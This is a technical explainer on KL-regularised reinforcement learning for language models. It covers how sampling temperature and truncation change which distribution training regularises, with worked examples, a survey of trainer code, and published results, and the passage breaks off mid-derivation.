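# Sampling temperature and truncation in KL-regularised training: which policy is being regularised

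## KL-regularised training, its target distribution, and how tokens are sampled

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a common way to adjust a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring rule assigns each response a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The penalty discourages the model from moving away from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage, and grows as their distributions over responses diverge. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. It is less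 common in training on checkable answers, where Lambert says many recipes switch it off.

The theory of KL-regularised training assumes that the training responses are sampled from the same distribution that training updates and that the penalty compares with the reference. Temperature and truncation, two settings in generation software, change how each token is sampled, so using them can break this assumption. It is then unclear which distribution the penalty regularises and which one training moves towards.

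### Policies, rewards and the KL divergence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it computes a real number z_v, the logit, for every token v in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Generation software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response y with L tokens is therefore a product (the prompt is left out of the notation from here on):

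π(y) = π(y_1) · π(y_2 | y_1) · … · π(y_L | y_1, …, y_{L−1})

In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy. The learner, π, is the policy being trained, and the reference policy, π_ref, is kept frozen. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) points out that a response has to be sampled token by token, but computing the probability of a finished response takes only one pass through the network. Computing both π(y) and π_ref(y) for every response y sampled in training therefore takes little compute.

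The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

The bracketed term is the log-ratio. It can be negative for a single response, but its average under π is never negative, and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The order of the arguments matters because the average is weighted by π. The divergence is large when the learner often produces responses that are rare under the reference, and small when the learner only stops producing some of the reference's responses. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so in practice the code averages the log-ratio over sampled responses.

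### The objective and the Gibbs target

With r(y) for the reward of response y, the KL-regularised objective is

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_{y∼π} is the average over responses from π and β is a positive constant that sets the rate of exchange. At β = 0.25, one unit of reward pays for four units of divergence. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list what the penalty is meant to limit: drift in the model's language, over-optimisation of the reward, and forgetting.

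A more basic reason for the penalty is that, without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) stresses that this collapse comes from the objective, not from a failure of the optimiser. It would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly.

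With the penalty, the optimum has a closed form. Put everything in J under one sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y) · log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The denominator inside the logarithm is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

π_Gibbs(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this back gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π_Gibbs)

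The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when π = π_Gibbs, so π_Gibbs, the Gibbs target, is the unique maximiser. Lambert derives it this way. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and infers uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and the Gibbs target as the posterior.

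Under the target, two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference, since the exponential factor cancels. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses this property to distinguish KL-regularised training from a rival method that widens the probability gaps between equally rewarded responses. A response with probability zero under the reference also has probability zero under the target, whatever its reward. At the target, the penalised reward, r(y) minus β times the log-ratio, equals β · log Z for every response, so shifting probability from one response to another would not improve the objective.

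The formula gives the optimum over all possible distributions. A real network may be unable to represent that optimum, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers rarely train to convergence. The Gibbs target is best understood as the distribution the objective pushes the policy towards, which a given run may or may not get near.

### An example with five tokens

Suppose a response is a single token from a vocabulary of five. The reference policy gives the tokens probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. The fourth token has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and β is 0.25.

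The exponential factor is exp(4), about 54.6, for the fourth token and 1 for the rest. Then Z = 0.96 + 0.04 × 54.6 ≈ 3.14, and the Gibbs target gives the fourth token 2.18/3.14, or about 0.69. The other four split the remaining 0.31 in their original proportions, so the first token is still 2.4 times as likely as the second, at 0.191 against 0.080.

The reference has J = 0.04, its expected reward, because its divergence from itself is zero. A policy that always outputs the fourth token gets the full reward of 1 but has a divergence penalty of 0.25 × log(1/0.04) ≈ 0.80, which leaves about 0.20. The Gibbs target gets 0.29, which is β · log Z. Raising the probability of the right answer from the target's 69% to 100% lowers J because the penalty increases by more than the expected reward.

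### The policy gradient and the baseline

Training cannot jump to the target. It changes the network's parameters θ in small steps along the gradient of J, which the code has to estimate from sampled responses. For the reward term, the identity ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y) turns the gradient of a sum into an average over samples:

∇E_{y∼π}[r(y)] = Σ_y r(y) · ∇π(y) = E_{y∼π}[r(y) · ∇log π(y)]

This is the policy gradient. The score, ∇log π(y), is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely, and the reward determines how far the update moves in that direction.

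The average of the score itself is zero. Probabilities sum to one, and the gradient of a constant vanishes:

E_{y∼π}[∇log π(y)] = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

A good deal rests on this line. For a start, it simplifies the penalty. Differentiating the KL divergence gives two terms, the average of log-ratio times score and the average of the score alone, and the latter drops out. What remains is

∇J = E_{y∼π}[ (r(y) − β · log-ratio(y)) · ∇log π(y) ]

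so the code can subtract the penalty from the reward, treat the result as a plain number and proceed as before. Shah and colleagues confirm that this placement gives an unbiased gradient. They also examine code that adds the log-ratio to the loss and differentiates it there. That version retains only the average score, so its expected effect is zero and the nominal penalty does not regularise anything. In their runs on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it made training unstable at several values of β.

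Subtracting a baseline b from the reward does not change the expected gradient, as long as b does not depend on the sampled response. The extra term is b times the average score, which is zero under π. This property, called baseline invariance, holds only when the responses are sampled from π. The difference r(y) − b is the advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the baseline. A sensible baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

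The example can be used to check the cancellation. For a softmax, the score of a sampled token has entry 1 − π(v) at that token's own logit and −π(v) at every other logit. If the learner equals the reference, the log-ratio is zero everywhere and only the reward counts. At the fourth logit, the score is +0.96 in the 4% of draws that yield the fourth token and −0.04 in the other 96%, so its average is 0.04 × 0.96 − 0.96 × 0.04 = 0. Weighting by the raw reward leaves only the draws of the fourth token, and the expected gradient at its logit is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. With the mean reward of 0.04 as baseline, the advantage is 0.96 for the fourth token and −0.04 for the others, and the expected gradient is 0.04 × 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.96 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0384. Unrewarded draws now contribute to the update, but its expected value is unchanged.

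Current practice often takes the baseline from a group. The code samples G responses to the same prompt and subtracts their mean reward from each; Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, note that some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. If one response in eight earns reward 1, its advantage is 0.875 and the others get −0.125 each. Strictly, the group mean breaks the rule for baselines, since it includes the response's own reward. The leave-one-out baseline, the mean of the other G − 1 rewards, obeys the rule and gives 1 and −0.143 in the same case. Han and Hu show that the two gradient estimates differ only by the constant factor (G − 1)/G, here 7/8, which the step size absorbs. (Division by the standard deviation is another matter, because that factor changes from group to group.)

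### Temperature and truncation

Temperature divides every logit by a positive number T before the softmax. The resulting sampler μ is

μ(v) = exp(z_v/T) / Σ_u exp(z_u/T), which is proportional to π(v)^(1/T)

A temperature below one sharpens the distribution and a temperature above one flattens it, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. The formula is undefined at T = 0, where software usually takes the most probable token, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. The probability of sampling a response with several tokens is the product of the tempered token probabilities, as *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) states. This product generally differs from the result of raising π(y) to the power 1/T and rescaling once, because each position has its own normalising sum, which depends on the tokens before it.

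Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gave the classic reason for doing so. It found that text sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2 Large was incoherent, and attributed this to a tail of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together likely enough to derail a passage. The common truncation rules all choose a set S of tokens to keep at each position, then rescale their probabilities to sum to one. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) writes out this shared form.

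μ(v) = π(v)/π(S) for v in S, and 0 otherwise

Here π(S), the kept mass, is the total probability that the learner gives to the kept tokens. The rules differ in how they choose S:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, goes down the ranking and stops as soon as the total probability reaches p.
- Min-p keeps every token with π(v) ≥ p_min · max_u π(u), so its threshold is a fixed fraction of the top token's probability.

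Top-p sampling always keeps tokens whose total probability is at least p, whereas the total kept by top-k can vary widely between positions, as Holtzman and colleagues observe. The twenty most likely tokens may hold nearly all the probability in one context and very little of it in another.

Applied to the reference distribution of the example, these settings give the following probabilities, with the Gibbs target alongside.

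| Token | Reference | T = 0.7 | T = 1.2 | Top-p 0.9 | Gibbs target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.721 | 0.542 | 0.632 | 0.191 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.206 | 0.261 | 0.263 | 0.080 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.032 |
| Fourth (reward 1) | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.057 | 0 | 0.695 |
| Fifth | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.003 |

With top-p 0.9, the first two tokens have a combined probability of only 0.85, so top-p also keeps the third, which brings the total to 0.95. Each kept token's probability is then divided by 0.95. Top-k with k = 3 would give the same column. Under min-p, whether the rewarded token is kept depends on p_min. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced min-p, recommends a p_min between 0.05 and 0.1. The rewarded token is removed at 0.1, where the threshold is 0.06, but kept at 0.05, where the threshold falls to 0.03.

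Temperature also affects which tokens truncation keeps. The implementations that Nguyen and colleagues describe apply temperature first, then apply the min-p threshold to the tempered probabilities. With T = 0.7 and p_min = 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.036 and the fourth token's probability falls to 0.015, so min-p removes a token that it keeps at T = 1. Top-p 0.9 after T = 0.7 keeps only the first two tokens, because together they hold 0.927 of the probability.

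In training, the sampling settings affect how often the rewarded token appears. A group of eight samples from the reference contains it at least once in about 28% of cases. This rises to 37% at T = 1.2 and falls to 11% at T = 0.7. With top-p 0.9, the token never appears in a training sample, however many groups the code draws, even though it should end up with 69% of the probability.

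## Which distribution is sampled, updated, penalised and deployed

The objective J and its gradient use the single symbol π for four distributions that a training system can set separately:

- The sampled distribution produces the training responses.
- The updated distribution is the one whose log-probability the trainer differentiates to get the score.
- The penalised distribution supplies the log π(y) in the log-ratio, which the code compares with the reference policy.
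- The deployed distribution produces users' responses after training.

Textbook theory assumes that the sampled, updated, penalised and deployed distributions are the same, and different results depend on different parts of that assumption. Baseline invariance requires the sampled and updated distributions to match. The average log-ratio is a KL divergence only if the samples come from the penalised distribution; otherwise it can be negative. The Gibbs target describes what users get only if the deployed distribution is the one that training optimised.

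### How the roles come apart

Training systems usually run two programs, an inference engine and a trainer. The inference engine, such as the open-source vLLM, generates the responses and takes temperature, top-k and top-p as settings. The trainer then computes each response's log-probabilities under the learner and the reference, and updates the learner. The response is a list of tokens that doesn't include the sampling settings, so the trainer uses the plain softmax unless its code applies those settings again.

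verl's *Rollout Correction*, part of the documentation of an open-source training framework, describes a closely related mistake as common. Many implementations assume that the trainer's own recent copy of the policy generated the samples, and ignore the policy that the engine actually used. The two typically differ a little even at temperature one, because the engine and the trainer round numbers differently.

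An engine can also return log-probabilities with the tokens, but these do not always match the distribution the tokens were sampled from. Wang and colleagues note that vLLM returns values from before truncation by default. It also offers "processed" values. According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, these reflect temperature, penalties and truncation as of version 0.10.2, whereas earlier versions computed them at an earlier stage. The same trainer code can therefore record a different distribution after a vLLM upgrade.

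Whoever serves the trained model chooses its sampling settings separately from those used in training. Suppose training in the five-token example reaches the Gibbs target with everything at temperature one, and a service then samples at T = 0.7. Users get the rewarded token 82% of the time instead of 69%, and the divergence from the reference rises from 1.63 to 2.19, but neither change would appear in the training log.

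### The configurations met in practice

In the table, π_T is the learner's distribution with its logits divided by T, and π_S is the learner's distribution renormalised over the kept set. The same subscripts apply to the reference. The table has no column for the deployed distribution because any row can be combined with any deployment setting.

| Configuration | Sampled | Updated | Penalty compares | How it comes about |
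|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at temperature one | π | π | π with π_ref | The engine samples from the plain softmax |
| Tied temperature, tempered reference | π_T | π_T | π_T with π_ref,T | The trainer divides both models' logits by T |
| Tied temperature, untempered reference | π_T | π_T | π_T with π_ref | The trainer divides only the learner's logits |
| Decoupled temperature | π_T | π | π with π_ref | Only the engine applies T |
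| Truncated sampler, untruncated learner | π_S | π | π with π_ref | Only the engine truncates |
| Truncated sampler, renormalised learner | π_S | π_S | π_S with π_ref or π_ref,S | The trainer rescales the learner over the kept set |

These configurations can pull the learner towards different distributions even with the same reward and β. Many runs combine a temperature with truncation, so they belong to two rows.

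The log-ratio at the first training step offers a partial check on which row a run belongs to. The learner is still a copy of the reference, so the log-ratio should be zero for every token. It is zero with everything at temperature one, with a tied temperature and a tempered reference, and with a decoupled temperature. It is nonzero if the trainer tempers only the learner. In the five-token example at T = 0.7, it starts at 0.18 for the first token and −0.98 for the rewarded one, and averages 0.042 over samples. It is also nonzero if the learner is renormalised and the reference is unrestricted. With top-p 0.9, each kept token has a log-ratio of −log 0.95, or about 0.05. A zero is weaker evidence than a nonzero value, because a decoupled temperature also gives zero.

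OpenAI's original RLHF code, from 2019, sampled from the whole vocabulary, with no top-k or top-p, and already divided the logits by the sampling temperature before computing the log-probability of a response. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce that code and match its learning curves. When the Hugging Face team left out the division in an informal test, the KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse. They give no figures, but this is an early report of harm from using different temperatures for sampling and for computing log-probabilities.

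The account does not state whether the frozen reference's logits were also divided by the temperature, but its worked example of the penalty suggests they were. In that example, the learner and the reference assign identical log-probabilities before the first update, so every token's penalty is zero. At a temperature other than one, this requires treating both models alike. Among current trainers, verl applies the temperature to both models. One function computes the learner's log-probabilities and another computes the reference's, and both read the temperature from the sampler's configuration. A verl run at T = 0.7 with a KL penalty therefore compares two tempered distributions.

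Many runs have no penalised distribution. According to the *grpo trainer* documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's training library, β is zero by default and the trainer then does not load a reference model. The documentation gives 0.001 as the value used for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* argues that the penalty in RLHF keeps the model among responses on which the learned reward model is reliable, and that an automatic check of correctness and length needs no such restriction. This argument addresses over-optimisation of a flawed reward, but not forgetting or drift in the model's language, which can occur however accurate the reward is.

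### Why people leave temperature one

The most deliberate reason is exploration. With a group baseline, if every response in a group fails, all their advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. A flatter sampling distribution produces rare correct responses more often, so the reward can contribute in some of these groups. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) varies the temperature within a response. It proposes high temperatures for tokens that carry the reasoning and low ones for tokens that state knowledge, where exploration mostly produces factual errors, and reports consistent gains on reasoning benchmarks. No single T then describes the sampler, and a trainer that ties its temperature to the sampler's would have to store one for each token.

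Truncation serves the opposite purpose of keeping junk tokens out of long responses. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95 kept 0.99 of the probability mass on average. Without truncation, roughly one token in a hundred would come from outside the kept set, or about 20 in a response of 2,000 tokens. Holtzman and colleagues found that such tokens could make GPT-2's output incoherent. It is less clear whether they still do much harm in training. When Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for ten steps, it scored 84.0% on held-out mathematics problems with untruncated sampling and 84.2% with truncation and a renormalised learner.

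Sampling is sometimes truncated without anyone choosing it. Developers publish models with a file of recommended generation settings, and an engine may use that file for any setting a request omits. Megatron-LM RL, one of the trainers that Wang and colleagues examined, sends requests without a top-k value. From the code, they infer that the server then applies the model's own setting, which for Qwen3 is top-k 20. A user could read the training configuration without learning that sampling is truncated. Older example recipes also truncated by default. Those from TRL versions 0.16 and 0.17 used top-k 50, EasyR1 0.3 used top-p 0.99, and Unsloth notebooks used min-p 0.1.

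### The T1 comparison

In *T1*, Hou, Lv and colleagues (January 2025) made an influential case for high sampling temperatures in training on mathematics. They first taught Qwen2.5-14B to write long reasoning that includes trial and error, then applied reinforcement learning, generally with 64 responses per prompt. They varied the sampling temperature and kept top-p at 0.95. The figures are percentages of problems solved on three mathematics benchmarks.

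| Training sampler | MATH500 | AIME | Omni-MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 10.3 | 28.5 |
| T = 0.9 | 78.2 | 19.1 | 32.0 |
| T = 1.1 | 84.6 | 29.0 | 37.8 |
| T = 1.2 | 86.4 | 29.3 | 38.6 |
| T = 1.3 | 84.6 | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| T = 1.2 with min-p 0.05 | 78.8 | 11.5 | 31.6 |

Runs at temperature 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps. Hou and colleagues suggest that training with a sharp sampler cannot recover once the model starts to repeat itself or write nonsense, because the sampler then hardly ever draws a coherent response to learn from. Adding min-p, which should have made high temperatures safer, made collapse more likely and repetition worse. It also removed most of the gain from training, and nearly all of the gain on AIME.

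The large differences in the table, such as the ten points on AIME between temperatures 0.9 and 1.1, are hard to dismiss, but 1.2 leads 1.1 by less than two points on each benchmark. The comparison also does not isolate temperature. Every run used truncation, and raising the temperature changes which tokens survive top-p. The training recipe also included a bonus for varied token choices and penalties for repetition, and its reference was a moving average of the learner rather than a frozen model. Collapse at temperature one is not a general rule either, so the T1 result is best read as a finding about one recipe. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported two 100-step runs on their 2-billion-parameter model, at temperature one without truncation, in which held-out accuracy rose from about 45% to 68% and 71%.

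### What current trainers and recipes do

The broadest evidence on practice is a survey that Wang and colleagues published with their experiments. They read the source code of 19 trainers from 18 software frameworks, without running it, and recorded each trainer's default sampling settings, whether the learner divides its logits by the sampling temperature, and how the trainer handles truncation. They did not record how each trainer treats the reference policy.

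| Handling of truncation | Learner divides by T | Learner does not divide by T |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects automatically | TRL AsyncGRPOTrainer, NeMo-RL, slime, prime-rl | |
| Offers a correction, off by default | verl, Unsloth, SkyRL | |
| Rejects truncated sampling | torchtitan RL | |
| No correction | OpenRLHF, TRL GRPOTrainer, open-instruct, AReaL, rLLM | Megatron-LM RL, ROLL, torchforge, OpenPipe ART, Atropos |

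The remaining trainer, tinker-cookbook, has no correction for truncation, and the survey could not determine how it treats temperature. Of the other 18, 13 divide by T, so tying the temperature is now the norm. Only four trainers correct for truncation automatically, and they do not cover every truncation rule. For example, slime corrects only for top-p, and NeMo-RL does not handle min-p. The survey did not count importance weights as a correction, because under truncation they rescale the mismatch drift without removing it.

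NVIDIA's NeMo-RL implements a renormalised learner. According to the *nemo_rl.algorithms.logits_sampling_utils* documentation, a module reapplies the temperature, top-k and top-p used in generation when the trainer computes log-probabilities. It determines the set of tokens to keep from the learner's logits, and tokens outside that set receive no gradient. Top-p requires sorting the vocabulary, which can contain about 152,000 tokens, at every position of every response, so the module sorts in chunks to avoid running out of memory. Other trainers, including prime-rl, avoid the recomputation through mask replay, in which the generation engine passes the trainer the kept set it used.

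Thirteen of the 19 trainers sample at temperature one without truncation by default, so a missing correction matters in them only when someone changes those settings. ROLL is the clearest exception. It samples at T = 0.95 with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50 by default, but its learner applies neither the temperature nor the truncation, so a user who changes nothing trains with both kinds of mismatch. The default temperature in torchtitan is 0.8, and its learner has divided by T only since October 2026.

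Wang and colleagues also collected 123 technical reports, papers and public recipes. They excluded 18 from their estimate of how common mismatch is, because they had chosen those 18 for using software that truncates by default. Of the remaining 105, 50 omit the sampling settings used in training. Of the 55 that include them, 46 sampled without truncation and with matching temperatures, and two truncated with a correction. The other seven (13%) had an uncorrected mismatch, five from truncation and two from temperature. The 13% describes public recipes, and most reports on large models are among the 50 that omit their settings. The sampling values commonly published for open models, such as top-p 0.95 with top-k 20, do not show how those models were trained, because they are evaluation settings and a developer may have used others in training.

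## When sampler and learner share a temperature: the shifted target

Most current trainers divide the learner's logits by the sampling temperature T. The sampled and updated distributions then match, baseline invariance holds, and the KL-regularised objective has a well-defined optimum. But that optimum is the model's distribution at temperature T, and the same logits give a different distribution at temperature one.

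We write p for the tempered learner, so p is proportional to π^(1/T) and π is proportional to p^T. To find what a tied temperature does to π, we therefore find the p that maximises the objective, raise it to the power T and rescale the result to sum to 1. The answer depends on whether the trainer also tempers the reference. We start with single-token responses, which are the simplest case.

### With a tempered reference

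The objective is E_{v∼p}[r(v)] − β · KL(p‖π_ref,T), where π_ref,T is proportional to π_ref^(1/T). This is the ordinary objective with p and π_ref,T in place of π and π_ref, so its optimum is the corresponding Gibbs target:

p*(v) ∝ π_ref(v)^(1/T) · exp(r(v)/β)

Raising this to the power T gives the distribution at temperature one:

π*(v) ∝ π_ref(v) · exp(T · r(v)/β)

The target again uses the original reference, but the reward is multiplied by T, so this is the Gibbs target for a penalty of β/T. With β = 0.25, training at T = 0.7 gives the same temperature-one target as an ordinary run with a penalty of 0.36, and training at T = 1.2 gives the same target as one with a penalty of 0.21. An experiment that compares sampling temperatures at a fixed β therefore also compares penalty strengths. For single tokens, setting the coefficient to β · T would keep the temperature-one target fixed as T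 changes.

TRL follows this scheme. One function in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* computes log-probabilities for both the learner and the reference, dividing the logits by the sampling temperature in both cases. It also computes entropy after the division, so both the entropy and the KL are measured at temperature T.

*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) adapts the temperature during training and applies the objective, including its KL term, to the tempered policy. If the trainer also tempers the reference, lowering T from 1.2 to 0.7 raises the effective penalty by 71%, even though the configured β stays the same.

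### With an untempered reference

If the trainer leaves the reference at temperature one, the objective is E_{v∼p}[r(v)] − β · KL(p‖π_ref), and p* is exactly the ordinary Gibbs target. A service that samples at the training temperature gives users the distribution that the theory promises. At temperature one, the same logits give

π*(v) ∝ π_ref(v)^T · exp(T · r(v)/β)

This is the whole Gibbs target raised to the power T, so it is flatter than the Gibbs target when T is below one and sharper when T is above one.

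The penalty is already nonzero at the first step, so its gradient pushes the learner to undo the temperature. Suppose all five tokens in the earlier example earn the same reward, so only the penalty can change the learner. With a tempered reference, the learner is already at its optimum and stays there. With an untempered reference and T = 0.7, training lowers the first token's temperature-one probability from 0.60 to 0.49 and raises the fourth's from 0.04 to 0.07. At T = 1.2, the first token's probability instead rises to 0.66 and the fourth's falls to 0.03.

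A network can make this change easily because the last layer of a language model is usually linear. Multiplying that layer's weights by T multiplies every logit by T, and p then equals π_ref at every position. In a run with a weak reward, this rescaling alone could make the measured KL fall in the early steps.

### The five-token example

The table gives the temperature-one distributions for the example with reward 1 on the fourth token and β = 0.25. Its last row gives the fourth token's probability when the service samples at the training temperature instead.

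| Token | Gibbs target | Tempered reference, T = 0.7 | Tempered reference, T = 1.2 | Untempered reference, T = 0.7 | Untempered reference, T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.191 | 0.371 | 0.103 | 0.230 | 0.162 |
| Second | 0.080 | 0.155 | 0.043 | 0.124 | 0.057 |
| Third | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.017 | 0.066 | 0.019 |
| Fourth (reward 1) | 0.695 | 0.407 | 0.835 | 0.567 | 0.762 |
| Fifth | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
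| Fourth, sampled at T | 0.695 | 0.455 | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.695 |

With a tempered reference, raising T from 0.7 to 1.2 doubles the rewarded token's probability at temperature one, with the same reward and β. With an untempered reference, that probability changes less, but the unrewarded tokens no longer keep their proportions from π_ref. The first token is 2.4 times as likely as the second under π_ref and under both tempered-reference targets. With an untempered reference, it is 1.8 times as likely at T = 0.7 and 2.9 times as likely at T = 1.2.

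The KL in the training log can overstate how far the learner has moved from the reference. At the optimum for T = 0.7 with a tempered reference, the trainer measures a KL of 1.23 between the tempered learner and the tempered reference. At temperature one, the KL between the same learner and the reference is only 0.66.

### The untempered reference as an entropy term

The difference between the two targets is clearer when the KL divergence is written as the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) minus the entropy H(π). The cross-entropy is the average of −log π_ref(v) under π, and is large when the learner produces tokens that are unlikely under the reference. The entropy is the average of −log π(v) under π, and is large when the learner spreads its probability widely. The usual penalty therefore discourages tokens unlikely under the reference and rewards variety, with the same weight β on both.

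Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the two parts separate weights. With weight a on entropy and b on cross-entropy, the objective is

E_{v∼π}[r(v)] + a · H(π) − b · H(π, π_ref)

and its optimum is proportional to π_ref^(b/a) · exp(r/a). Both tied-temperature targets have this form. A tempered reference gives a = b = β/T, which is an ordinary KL penalty of a different strength. An untempered reference gives a = β/T but leaves b at β. Its temperature-one target is therefore the optimum of an ordinary temperature-one objective with the nominal KL penalty and an added term α · H(π), where

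α = β/T − β = β(1 − T)/T

The term is an entropy bonus for T below one and an entropy penalty for T above one. In the example, α is 0.107 at T = 0.7 and −0.042 at T = 1.2. A developer who raises the temperature to encourage exploration without changing the reference ends up with a less varied target at temperature one than the nominal β implies. The two objectives have the same optimum but take different values away from it, so training may approach it by different paths.

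Slocum and colleagues introduced the separate weights to increase variety. They point out that typical values of β, between 0.01 and 0.1, greatly exaggerate majority preferences. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and the reference finds both equally likely, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time. Raising only the entropy weight counteracts this. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct with a/b = 2, the ratio that an untempered reference gives at T = 0.5. The resulting model wrote more varied stories than one trained with a standard preference method. Sampling the standard model at temperature 1.4 also increased variety, but filled the text with non-words.

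### Tempered and tilted distributions

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, study a family that contains all of these targets. They call a distribution of the form

π_ref(y)^k · exp(w · r(y)), rescaled to sum to one,

The family is "tempered and tilted". The exponent k acts as an inverse temperature on the reference, and w sets how far the reward tilts the result. SLOP stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, a product of several models' probabilities, each raised to its own power. For single tokens, the tied-temperature targets fall in the family as follows.

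| Distribution | Exponent k on the reference | Weight w on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tempered reference, sampled at T | 1/T | 1/β |
| Tempered reference, at temperature one | 1 | T/β |
| Untempered reference, sampled at T | 1 | 1/β |
| Untempered reference, at temperature one | T | T/β |

Training against a reference tempered at temperature T is equivalent to keeping the original reference and adding β(1 − T)/T · log π_ref(v) to the reward. At T = 0.7, the added term favours tokens that are already likely under the reference. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) treats the extreme case in which the reference's log-probability is the entire reward. The optimum is then the reference raised to the power 1 + 1/β, so the model becomes sharper even with no outside reward.

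Whether an exponent other than one helps depends on how reliable the reward is. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino tested this on multiple-choice science questions with a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each answer was a single letter, so they could compute the distribution exactly. They used an artificial reward with a known error rate, fitted k and w on 200 questions, and tested on the other 4,041. The best k was close to zero with a very accurate reward, which all but ignores the reference, and larger with a moderately accurate reward. The experiments involved no training, but they suggest that no single exponent is best in general. A tied temperature sets k through a parameter that people usually choose for other reasons, such as exploration.

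### Tempering tokens is not tempering responses

The formulas so far apply to a single token choice. For longer responses, tempering each token differs from tempering the whole response, because each position has its own normalising sum. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two agree only if the product of those sums is the same for every response.

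*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example in which the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and each response is two tokens long. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After a, the next token is a with probability 0.9; after b, each token has probability 0.5. The table compares the two kinds of tempering at T = 0.5.

| Response | Model | Each token tempered | Whole response tempered |
|---|---|---|---|
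| aa | 0.54 | 0.684 | 0.777 |
| ab | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| ba | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.107 |
| bb | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.107 |

Responses that begin with b have a total probability of 0.308 under token-level tempering and 0.213 under response-level tempering. At the first position, token-level tempering uses only the two token probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. The response-level result also depends on the probabilities of the full responses, and b leads to two moderately likely responses while a leads to one very likely response.

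Tomihari and Sato give the exact size of this gap. It depends on the Rényi entropy of what follows each token, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H_k(q) = log(Σ_x q(x)^k) / (1 − k)

With k = 1/T, moving from token-level to response-level tempering multiplies the odds of a over b by exp((1 − k) · (H_k after a − H_k after b)). In the example, k is 2 and the entropies are 0.20 after a and 0.69 after b, so the factor is 1.64 and the odds rise from 2.25 to 3.69.

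Token-level and response-level tempering can favour different first tokens, as *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) shows with another two-token case. Slocum and colleagues note that response-level tempering keeps the ranking of whole responses, whereas token-level tempering may not. Raising the token-level temperature can also lower the entropy of the responses, contrary to what users tend to assume, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows with a toy language model.

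### Why β/T is exact only for the last token

With a tempered reference, the optimum over whole responses is p*(y) ∝ π_ref,T(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π_ref,T(y) is the product of the tempered token probabilities. Finding the corresponding probability of each token means working backwards from the end. A finished response is worth its reward. An unfinished text s has a soft value, which is an average over its possible continuations that gives extra weight to the better ones:

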